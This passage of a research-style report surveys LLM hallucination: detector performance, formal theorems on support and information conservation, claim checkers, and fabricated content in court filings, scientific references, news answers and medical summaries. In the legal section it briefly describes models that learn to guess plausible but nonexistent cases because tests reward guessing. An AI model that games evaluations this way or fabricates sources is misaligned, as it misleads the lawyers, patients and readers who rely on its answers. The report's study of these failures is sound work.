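Labeled errors make detection possible for every collection on a numbered list. In this version, the adversary labels every statement in turn as true or false, and the detector checks whether the model would produce any of those labeled false. If the model makes errors, one of them will eventually appear with its label; otherwise, the detector never reports an error. In the example with numbers, if only 1, 2 and 3 are true, the detector will find the error when it receives 4 labeled false.

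Karbasi and colleagues conclude that this result helps explain why human feedback has been so important in training. The theorem only partly supports this conclusion, because its labels eventually cover every false statement, whereas human reviewers label a tiny fraction. The detector also judges the model as a whole and may take any amount of time, and there is no point at which its verdict is known to be final. The result still agrees with Karpowicz's argument, since the labels bring in information about truth from outside.

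### How well internal signals work on average

A common measure of a detector is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random false answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Mason and Anand tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 200 questions, half with known answers and half with none, such as questions about invented people and diseases. The best signal of fabrication was the entropy, or spread, of the model's next-token probabilities, with an AUC of 0.757 (0.5 is chance). The models' stated confidence had an AUC of only 0.28 to 0.36, so they were usually more confident when they were fabricating.

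The researchers then used different signals to choose which answers to check. Without checks, 75.8% of the answers were right. The table shows the accuracy after checking a fixed share of the answers. The column for random checks shows what the accuracy would be if each check of a wrong answer corrected it.

| Share checked | Chosen at random | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy | Entropy, plus a lookup for citations |
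|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

Checking the 30% of answers with the highest entropy removed about 60% of the errors, twice as many as random checks would. Choosing answers by word count was almost as effective, because fabrications tended to be longer. Entropy also failed on citations. The models wrote invented references fluently and with low entropy, while real ones required specific details that raised the entropy. The researchers therefore added a lookup against outside evidence to test whether a cited source exists.

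Other models give different results. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a model that runs on users' own devices. The model's average confidence was about 99%, but its confidence was almost useless for finding errors, with AUCs of 0.529 and 0.519 on two tasks. Comparing five sampled answers to the same question worked better. On factual questions, its AUC was 0.194 higher than that of the best signal that needed only one answer.

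Sun and colleagues turned their scores for attention heads and feedforward blocks into a detector, also called ReDeEP, and reported AUCs of 0.733 and 0.746 for two versions on the RAGTruth dataset. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk, Karpowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that most of this success could be explained more simply by differences in hallucination rates among RAGTruth's three types of task. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses when turning structured data into text, 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarizing.

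A detector can therefore score well by recognizing the task. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every data-to-text response and no others, and its AUC was 0.712. Within each task, ReDeEP's AUC was 0.395 for data-to-text, 0.636 for questions and 0.577 for summaries. When they tuned ReDeEP on RAGTruth and tested it on another dataset, SQuAD, its AUC was 0.516. The other detectors they tried also fell close to chance on new datasets. The imbalance between tasks may explain part of the correlation that Sun and colleagues found between hallucination and the activity of these components, but it doesn't explain the effects of their interventions.

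*PARALLAX* (2026) reran several detectors with corrected code and found that most were close to chance. Two did consistently better, averaging AUCs of about 0.88 on one benchmark across twelve model architectures. One of them, SAPLMA, had scored only 0.55 when Dubanowska and colleagues trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, so a high score on one dataset may not carry over to another.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that these results are mixed because internal activity mainly shows whether a model is recalling something, and a model can recall a false association. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears with Chicago, which helps a model answer correctly that he studied there but can also lead it to claim he was born there.

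To separate such errors from plain guesses, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They classed an error as driven by an association if this changed the model's probabilities more than it did on average for correct answers. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 of these errors and 7,381 others on 12,293 questions. Detectors reached AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on the other errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors driven by associations. When trained to decline, the model learned to refuse on 82% of the other errors but only 33% of those driven by associations.

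Errors driven by associations were also more common for famous subjects, at 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. They may therefore be a larger share of the errors users encounter than of those in the test. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found the same weakness in a range of detectors, most of which were barely better than chance when the false association was strongest.

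A model's internal activity can still contain useful information that its answers don't reveal. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that internal activity predicted which errors a model would be able to correct, while the outward signals tested did not. A developer could use this activity to decide which answers to check, but the check itself needs evidence from elsewhere.

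### Testing support instead of truth

Karpowicz's support theorem describes such a check. Someone first authorizes a body of evidence E, such as a set of documents, without consulting the true answer. The next step is to form the closure of E, written E*, which contains the evidence and everything that follows from it by permitted reasoning steps, however many steps that takes. If K(r) is the set of claims in an answer r, the answer has support when

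K(r) ⊆ E*

which means that every claim in the answer lies inside the closure.

For example, suppose the evidence states that a ferry leaves at 9:00 and that the crossing takes two hours. If arithmetic is a permitted step, the closure includes an arrival time of 11:00. Another step adds that the ferry arrives before noon. The answer "It arrives at 11:00 and serves breakfast" as a whole lacks support because the claim about breakfast lies outside the closure.

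The result depends only on the answer and the closure, so checking doesn't require knowing when the ferry really arrives or how the model produced its answer. A program can always complete the check if the answer contains finitely many claims and the program can decide, for any claim, whether it belongs to the closure.

Requiring that a program can decide whether a claim belongs to the closure is demanding. Karpowicz limits the computation used in each reasoning step but not the number of steps, so the closure can be infinite. In a rich system such as first-order logic, a program that searches for a proof will find one if it exists, but may run forever if it doesn't. No program can give the right verdict in every case for such a system. More restricted systems, such as a timetable with simple arithmetic, don't have this problem.

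A checker that works for every possible answer must also, in effect, determine the whole closure, meaning every claim that follows from the evidence. If someone submitted each possible claim as a separate answer, the checker's verdicts would show which ones follow. A checker with a narrower job needs only part of the closure. For example, one that handles only arrival times doesn't have to determine whether the ferry serves breakfast.

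Karpowicz uses two examples to show that an answer can be true but unsupported, or supported but false. In one, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the authorized documents cover the country's population and largest cities but not its government. The model answers "Canberra". This is true, but the documents don't imply it, so the checker marks it as unsupported. It would mark "Sydney" as unsupported for the same reason. The check can't distinguish correct memories from false ones because it treats both as outside the evidence.

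In the other example, a document wrongly states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. An answer that water boils at 100°C on the summit of Everest follows from the document, so it is supported, although the true figure is about 70°C. A model that gave the true figure from memory would fail the check unless another authorized document supported that figure. A user who wants true answers still has to judge whether the sources are reliable.

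Much of the theorem follows directly from its definitions, but it makes clear what someone must supply before an answer can be checked. It also assumes that more evidence never removes a conclusion, though in everyday reasoning it often does. If a museum opens on Mondays, we can conclude that it will be open next Monday, until we learn that next Monday is a public holiday and the museum closes on public holidays. Karpowicz acknowledges that this kind of reasoning needs a more complex definition of the closure. Conflicting sources are also a problem, because if one timetable gives 9:00 and another gives 9:30, both departure times have support.

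### Why useful reasoning breaks strict conservation

A stricter rule would forbid a model from adding anything to its evidence. Karpowicz calls this strict information conservation and proves that it rules out useful reasoning.

Suppose a model reasons in n steps, which add the sets of statements K_1 to K_n. Let μ(K | Q) measure how much information relevant to the question Q a set K makes accessible. Strict conservation requires

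μ(K_1 ∪ … ∪ K_n | Q) = 0

Karpowicz calls reasoning meaningful if at least one step has a μ above zero. Because μ can't decrease when a set grows, and the union contains every step, the union's μ must then be above zero too. Meaningful reasoning therefore always breaks strict conservation.

In the ferry example, the arrival time of 11:00 is new accessible information, even though it follows from the evidence. A rule against new information would forbid both the arrival time and the claim about breakfast. Such a rule may suit a database that only returns stored records, but an assistant that has to draw conclusions needs a rule that limits them to the closure.

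"Conservation" means something different here than in the auction theorem, where it requires the components' transfers to sum to zero. Karpowicz warns against confusing the two. A mechanism with no transfers satisfies the zero-sum condition even if it works out the ferry's arrival time and so breaks strict conservation. This result therefore does not support the claim that balanced transfers prevent fabrication.

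### Retrieving documents and then summarizing them

Many systems try to prevent fabrication through retrieval-augmented generation, which means searching a collection of documents before the model answers. Karpowicz analyzes a cautious version that retrieves passages from trusted documents, shows them to the user word for word, and only then has a language model summarize them.

Software can easily check the quotations by comparing each one with the original text. Checking that the system has retrieved everything relevant is harder, because the retrieved passages may not show that something is missing. For example, the system might find a museum's regular opening hours but miss a notice about a closure. The retrieved passages would then fully support a summary that gives the regular hours, but the summary could mislead the user.

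The model combines information again when it writes the summary, drawing on several passages and its own stored knowledge. If one passage reports that a company opened a factory in 2021, and another that its profits rose in 2022, the model might write that profits rose because of the factory. Both facts would be quoted accurately, but neither passage supports the causal claim. Karpowicz applies the theorem on averaged forecasts to this stage, but the studies of conflicts between stored knowledge and documents are better evidence of the risk.

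Recent models still add unsupported material to summaries. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites October 2026 results from Vectara, which measured hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Gemini 4 Argon, which rarely guesses on the AA-Omniscience questions, had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that declines to answer when it doesn't know a fact may still add unsupported material when it summarizes a document.

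Karpowicz concludes that the three-stage system moves the problem to users, who have to compare the summary with the passages. They may lack the expertise to do this, or may accept a summary because it is convincing. But the system provides a fixed body of evidence, so a program can attempt the comparison.

### How well automatic checkers perform

LLM-AggreFact, a widely used test of programs that check claims against evidence, contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Each claim comes with a document and a human judgment of whether the document supports it. The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepts every claim therefore scores 50%.

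In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, reported that it scored 79.5%, level with the best published system, nimble-v4-max. Averaged over the datasets, GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and rejected 77.2% of the unsupported ones.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. At these rates, the checker would catch 77 of the unsupported claims and miss 23. It would also reject 163 of the 900 supported claims. Only 3% of the claims it accepted would be unsupported, compared with 10% of all the claims, but about two thirds of its warnings would be false alarms.

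Performance varies greatly between datasets. GauntletScore caught only 33 of 57 unsupported claims in summaries of full news articles, but still had the highest balanced accuracy on that dataset. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, the leading systems all scored about 60%.

GauntletScore combines several judgments. Two models read every claim, and a third reads it too unless both are confident that the document supports it. Evidence from the same origin counts only once, which guards against the double counting that can occur when a system multiplies forecasts. The first two models settled 20% of the claims alone, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. On a sample of 2,992 claims, however, the whole system scored 80.0% and the third model alone scored 79.6%, which is not a significant difference. The whole system accepted more supported claims than the third model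 but caught fewer unsupported ones.

An average score can also hide errors on the claims that matter most. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six models on 1,913 claims from answers about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on claims that added background.

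### Why "follows from" is hard to decide

Checkers have to interpret ordinary language, where people rarely state which reasoning steps they permit. On a dataset based on Wikipedia citations, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported claims. AI agents reviewed a sample of its errors on this dataset and found that it often rejected a fair paraphrase or rejected a claim over a trivial missing detail. A more lenient checker would accept these claims, but it might also accept claims that differ from the evidence in ways that matter.

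A sentence can also be partly supported. A document may confirm that a museum opened in 1902 but not that it is the oldest in the city. *Wyvern* (2026), a system that writes reports with citations, therefore splits sentences into the smallest separate claims before checking them. Splitting can also introduce errors. If a program splits "Profits rose because the company opened a factory" into a claim about profits and a claim about the factory, both may pass, but the unsupported causal link is never checked.

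Some researchers avoid this vagueness by translating text into formal logic. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. The translations use only true-or-false conditions and simple numerical limits, so a program called a solver can determine whether a conclusion follows. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) applies a similar approach to policy documents and a chatbot's answers about them.

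The solver's result is only as reliable as the translation. Consider the rule "The alarm must sound if the pump stops or the pressure falls and the valve is open." If the pump stops while the valve is closed, the alarm must sound on one reading but not on the other. The dialysis study looks for such ambiguities by having a model translate the same requirement several times and comparing the results, but this can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

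*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a strong model translated only 38 of 150 randomly chosen statements perfectly into formal language. A solver can prove that a conclusion follows from the formal version, but that proof doesn't show that the formal version matches the original text. A model then has to explain the solver's result in ordinary language, and the paper finds that this step can go wrong even when the translation and the proof are correct.

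## What this means for law, medicine, news and research

Lawyers, doctors, journalists and scientists usually need more than one fact from a model. A legal brief, a hospital summary or an answer about an election contains many claims, and one false claim can spoil the whole text. An error rate that seems small for a single claim can therefore be a serious problem.

### How small error rates add up

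If a document makes twenty independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 99.9% per claim, it is 98%. For 99% of such documents to be free of errors, each claim would need a 99.95% chance of being right.

Errors in the same document usually aren't independent, because one bad source can make several claims false. Even so, if a share p of all claims are false, a document with n claims contains np false ones on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is at most np. With twenty claims and a 1% error rate, that limit is 20%, close to the 18% for independent errors. If every document were either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance would be only 1%.

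Real answers fall between these extremes. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with web search on 3,135 questions about politics and current events. An automated judge checked every verifiable claim in the answers. The fourth column of the table shows how many answers would contain a false claim if errors were independent and every answer had the average number of claims.

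| Model | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with a false claim, if independent | Answers with a false claim, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 11% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 30% | 24.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 53% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 50% | 42.9% |

The observed figures are somewhat lower, as expected if errors cluster and answers vary in length. Grok made fewer errors per claim than Claude, but slightly more of its answers contained an error, partly because it made more claims.

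The judge was also sometimes too strict. Experts were supposed to call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and even they agreed only moderately. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and other experts had accepted, and they considered the rejection correct or defensible about 60% of the time. Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of all the judge's rejections were correct or defensible, so the true error rates are probably a little lower than those in the table.

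### Answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study of AI answers to news questions by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was a problem in 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

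The EBU still cited this study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). It also reports that 10% of respondents to a large annual survey now use chatbots for news. The assistants have changed a lot since the EBU tested them, so newer studies are a better guide to their accuracy.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, they generated multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC stories in six languages, 2,100 in all. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

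These figures overstate chatbots' accuracy, because a chatbot can eliminate wrong options in a multiple-choice question. When the researchers asked the same questions both ways on one later day, accuracy averaged 87% with options and about 71% without them.

Three models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which was also one of the models tested, sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. All three assigned the same cause to only 54.5% of them, so the share for each cause is approximate.

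| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Search found nothing useful | 38.8% |
| Search found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The chatbot had the right information but gave a malformed answer | 9.2% |
| The chatbot overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs | 8.2% |
| The chatbot confused people, places, dates or qualifications, or misread the source | 11.1% |

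Failed retrieval accounts for most of these errors. The events happened after the models' training ended, so the weights couldn't contain information about them. Without web search, the models Suzgun and colleagues tested were right 51% to 61% of the time, compared with 89% to 97% with search. Random guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time.

The errors in the second row are harder to classify. A BBC story in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10% to 12%. A chatbot that answered from the English sources gave a supported answer that was wrong for the question. A perfect program for checking answers against the retrieved documents would have accepted it. Such errors were especially common in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages.

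Only the last two rows, about 19% of the errors, fit the idea that a model goes wrong when it combines information it already has. The 8.2% of errors in which a chatbot overrode its evidence resemble the conflict between stored knowledge and documents that Sun and colleagues studied. But Suzgun and colleagues observed only the chatbots' answers and citations, so their results don't show whether internal components competed, let alone whether the knowledge was contested in Karpowicz's sense.

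The chatbots answered 88% to 96% of accurate questions correctly, but only 19% to 70% of questions that contained a subtle mistake. The most vulnerable one answered as if the false premise were true 64% of the time. This drop doesn't follow from any of the formal arguments. The closest explanation comes from the experiments of Gao and colleagues, who made models more likely to accept false premises by amplifying a small set of neurons.

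Chatbots seem to handle well-known falsehoods better. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Fact-checkers may already have published corrections of such stories, which they wouldn't do for a detail that one user misremembered.

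These tests are a poor measure of overcautious answers. An evasive answer contains few claims that NewsBench could mark as false. In the multiple-choice test, a chatbot that declined to choose got no credit, so the scoring favored guessing.

### Fabricated citations in court filings

In law, the most visible failure is a citation to a case that doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. It listed 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a software vendor's analysis of the database, lists 14 US decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in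 2026 up to early October. Many of the other cases involve people who represent themselves.

These numbers aren't error rates, because they leave out fabricated citations that nobody noticed or that lawyers caught before filing. There is also no count of filings in which AI caused no trouble. The numbers depend, too, on how often judges and opposing lawyers look up citations. The rise doesn't prove that models have become worse, because wider use of AI could explain it even if models have improved.

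Checking whether a cited case exists can catch a fabricated one, but it misses a real case cited for something the court didn't decide. A brief can also omit a decision that hurts the client's argument, and a database of fabrications wouldn't record that omission.

Rare facts explain only some of these failures. Other decisions and articles cite important cases repeatedly, so the bound based on facts that appear once in the training data gives no reason to expect a model to make up facts about them. The bound could apply to an obscure ruling that appears in a single document.

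Often, though, the problem lies in the request. A lawyer may ask for a case that supports a particular argument when no such case exists. The model should say so, but one that has learned to guess will supply a plausible name instead. Kalai and colleagues' explanation, that models learn to guess because tests reward it, fits this error better than any theorem about how components combine.

Language models can still hallucinate when they search a legal database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools with retrieval. The companies have had time to improve those tools, so the rates may be different now.

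None of the theories explains why lawyers file citations without looking them up. Stanford CIS, a research center on internet law, examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly came from solo practices and small firms. These lawyers may have fewer people to check their drafts, or they may use different tools.

### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific references provide better measurements because researchers can look up millions of them automatically. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They counted a reference as unmatched if they couldn't find its title in large academic databases or on Google Scholar.

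Some real references are always hard to find, so the researchers subtracted the share that went unmatched before language models came into wide use. For example, if 1% of references were unmatched before and 1.3% are now, the method attributes the extra 0.3% to AI. This estimates how common invented references are but doesn't identify which ones are invented.

By August 2025, the estimated rate of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central (published biomedical articles) and 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law). Zhao and colleagues estimate that these archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

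A second audit found far fewer fabricated references. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, 2026) checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central and identified 4,046 as fabricated. The share of papers containing one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. With about 39 checked references per paper, the 2026 figure is roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of the rate Zhao and colleagues found for the same collection in August 2025.

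Both groups found a steep rise, and their methods probably explain much of the difference between their results. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with an identifier, such as a DOI, so they would miss invented references without one. They counted a reference as fabricated only if the identifier led elsewhere and the title appeared in no database. They estimated that 91% of the references they flagged were fabricated, but didn't estimate how many they missed. Zhao and colleagues could catch references without identifiers, but a change in how authors cite obscure material could also affect their estimate.

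Both methods miss some errors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers. It describes a reference with a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors. A search for the title alone would not reveal the error. Citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't make is even harder to detect, and Zhao and colleagues believe it is more common than inventing a paper.

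Moderators and reviewers don't catch most of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references in arXiv submissions pass moderation. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and were later published in journals, and 85.3% of those references were still in the published versions.

Kalai and Vempala's bound doesn't explain most invented references, so limited memory or a familiar author's name may be the cause. When an invented reference named real authors, those authors had published 68.8% more papers than authors cited in comparable real references, which points to familiar names. A well-known name may prompt a model to attach a plausible title to it, as Claude did with Andrej Karpathy. But the audits show only what authors published, so they can't establish which mechanism produced the invented references.

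The rate of invented references in published papers rose quickly over three years, mainly because of how people use models. arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also tended to have more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). A theorem about a model's architecture can't explain such a fast rise, especially since the models improved.

Automatic citation checkers could help, but they produce many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 of the references by hand and found problems with the other 33.

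| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

False alarms would be a bigger burden in an ordinary collection of papers, where invented references are much rarer. Suppose 27 of 10,000 references are invented, as Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central implies. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would catch 26 of them but also flag about 5,000 good ones. The table's rates come from a small sample of three documents, and some of the false alarms there were caused by badly extracted text, so a cleaner list of references should produce fewer.

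The databases that checkers rely on are also becoming less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for papers that don't exist. These entries were created because other papers cite the nonexistent ones. A checker that accepts such an entry as proof will approve the same false reference in the next paper that copies it.

### Summaries of medical records

When a model summarizes a patient's record, the record is in the prompt. A blood test result appears in no training document, but the model doesn't have to recall it, so the bounds based on missing facts and limited memory don't apply to information in the record.

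Unsupported statements are fairly rare in model-written clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences from such notes. They judged 1.47% of the sentences to be hallucinated, and 44% of those to be serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If errors were independent, about 26% of twenty-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination, and about 12% would contain a serious one.

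Not every unsupported statement is false. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* describes a summary that gave a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Neither doctor on the call had mentioned it, but they had said the patient was confused and had a history of cirrhosis. The reviewers labeled such inferences hallucinations but didn't report them as inaccurate. The diagnosis counts as supported only if the permitted reasoning steps include medical inference.

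Other errors in the same study were plainly false statements. Several times, a doctor said a drug was under consideration or ready to give, and the summary recorded that the patient had received it. This resembles the loss of qualifications in the news test, where a proposal might be reported as a law. The call contained the correct information, so neither missing facts nor failed retrieval can explain these errors. Stored associations may have outweighed the wording of the call, but the study didn't examine the model's internal activity.

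Omissions are more common. *OmitEHR* (2026) introduces a program that ranks information a hospital summary may have left out. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 model-written summaries. They agreed on at least one clinically important omission in 24 of the 25, with an average of 2.84 per summary. A comparison system that used a language model as a judge found an omission they agreed on in only 12 of the summaries. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) also reports that automated judges of clinical notes are weak at detecting omissions.

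A Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, seems to contradict this. Only 6.8% of the model's summaries scored low for completeness, though those low scores came from omissions, not fabrications. The two studies measured different things. A reader can consider a summary complete enough overall and still agree, when shown a particular missing detail, that it should have been included. OmitEHR's test also didn't include summaries written by doctors, who leave things out too.

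The formal arguments say almost nothing about which facts a summary will omit. Karpowicz's error cost counts omissions, but his theorem doesn't predict them. The test of support can't detect them either, because an empty summary contains no unsupported claims. Completeness needs a check in the opposite direction. If I is the set of important facts in the record and K(r)* is everything that follows from the summary, then the summary is complete when

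I ⊆ K(r)*

Someone has to decide what belongs in I, and clinicians disagree. At least one of the two clinicians considered 141 of OmitEHR's 250 suggestions important, but both agreed on only 71. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a statistical safety check for medical summaries, also defines an omission as something important that the summary doesn't cover.

### A separate measure for each stage

Retrieval failures, unsupported additions and omissions need different remedies, so a developer has to know which occurred. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), proves that a retrieval system with several stages needs at least as many independent measures as stages.

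Suppose one system finds the right document 90% of the time and reads it correctly 60% of the time, while another has those rates reversed. If either kind of failure leads to a wrong answer, both systems are right 54% of the time. That score doesn't show that the first needs better reading and the second needs better search. Any formula that combines the two rates into a single continuous score has the same limitation, because some different pairs of rates must get the same score.

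Having enough measures doesn't guarantee that they are independent. Guo used 500 questions to test a common "faithfulness" score, which is supposed to measure how well a model uses its documents. The score changed about as much when the retrieval changed as when the writing did, so a developer couldn't use it to identify which stage had failed.

In NewsBench, Claude cited the best sources, with an average quality score of 81.5, but only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims. GPT-5.5 had a lower source score, 74.3, but 91.1% of its answers were free of false claims. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference.

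The number of stages is partly the developer's choice, as the number of channels was in Karpowicz's third theorem. A developer could treat search as one stage or divide it into writing a query, finding pages and ranking them. A division is useful if it corresponds to something the developer can repair. Suzgun and colleagues point out that the model often writes the query and chooses the source, so even an error labeled "retrieval" may begin with the model.

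Guo's thesis presents sixteen results as design specifications, including the retrieval result. Each gives a boundary that a developer can calculate, the consequence of crossing it, and a rule for what to do instead. The thesis's title refers to another of these results, a limit on how long a chain of reasoning a transformer can carry out accurately. Beyond that limit, systems that use tools do better.

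This is a sensible way to use an impossibility theorem, but the specification has to include the theorem's conditions. The thesis cites Karpowicz's theorem in its older, unconditional wording, while the current version applies only to contested knowledge. A designer who followed the older wording might give up truthfulness or completeness to resolve a conflict the system doesn't have.

### Design choices

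The four uses call for different safeguards:

| Use | Decline when | Quote word for word | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings | No database contains the case | The passage that the argument relies on | That the case exists and supports the argument |
| Scientific references | No reliable database lists the paper | The finding that the author cites | Title, authors and identifier, then the claim |
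| News answers | Search finds no report of the event | Figures, with their date and scope | The question's premise, and whether the source answers it |
| Medical summaries | The record doesn't settle the point | Doses, test results and the status of each drug | The summary against the record, then the record against the summary |

Declining to answer is most useful when a search finds nothing. The six chatbots in the BBC test were wrong on 11.9% of the questions. If they had declined whenever an error came from a search that found nothing useful, that figure would have fallen to 7.3%. In practice, a chatbot could detect the failed search but not whether its guess was wrong, so it would also withhold some correct guesses. Declining wouldn't help with the 32.7% of errors in which the search found the wrong source, because the chatbot would have no sign that anything was missing.

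Quotations help readers catch those errors. A reader who sees that a figure comes from an English report on a different date can notice the mismatch. An exact quotation also preserves the difference between a drug the doctor considered and one the patient received. But quotations take time to read, and they don't show what a summary has left out.

Checking every claim can greatly improve a long document, but it takes some extra work. Suppose a model writes twenty claims that are each 99% accurate, and a checker catches 77% of the unsupported claims and rejects 18% of the good ones, as GauntletScore did on average. If every false claim is unsupported and someone corrects the false claims the checker catches, the share of documents with no errors rises from 82% to about 95%. Someone also has to review the three or four good claims per document that the checker rejects.

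Whether checking is worthwhile depends on what an error costs. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a court ordered a lawyer to pay the other side more than $55,000 for the time it spent on fabricated citations. If looking up a citation costs $20 of a lawyer's time and a fabricated one would cost $55,000, the lookup pays for itself whenever the chance of such a penalty is above about 1 in 2,750. Even a very accurate model is unlikely to bring the chance low enough to make the lookup unnecessary.

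Courts have made it fairly clear that the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for any remaining errors. An amendment to Florida's court rules requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library. This responsibility gives lawyers a strong reason to check their citations, which is easy to do with databases of real cases. Opponents and judges still spend time finding fabrications.

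A doctor who signs a model's summary can find an omission only by rereading the record, which is the work the summary was meant to save. A hospital could use a program like OmitEHR to direct the doctor to a few likely omissions, and keep the full record one click away. If the doctor and the program both miss an omission, the patient bears the harm.

In science, errors mostly affect later readers. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the audit flagged for fabricated references remain uncorrected. Journals could reject references with no matching database record, but they would need people to review false alarms, especially for older books and work in languages the databases cover poorly.

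People who get their news from chatbots have the least protection. They often can't tell that an answer is wrong, and no editor has approved it. The EBU wants enforceable accountability for AI companies over the accuracy of AI-generated news. Without it, a company gains users when its chatbot gives a complete answer, but the reader bears most of the harm if that answer is false.
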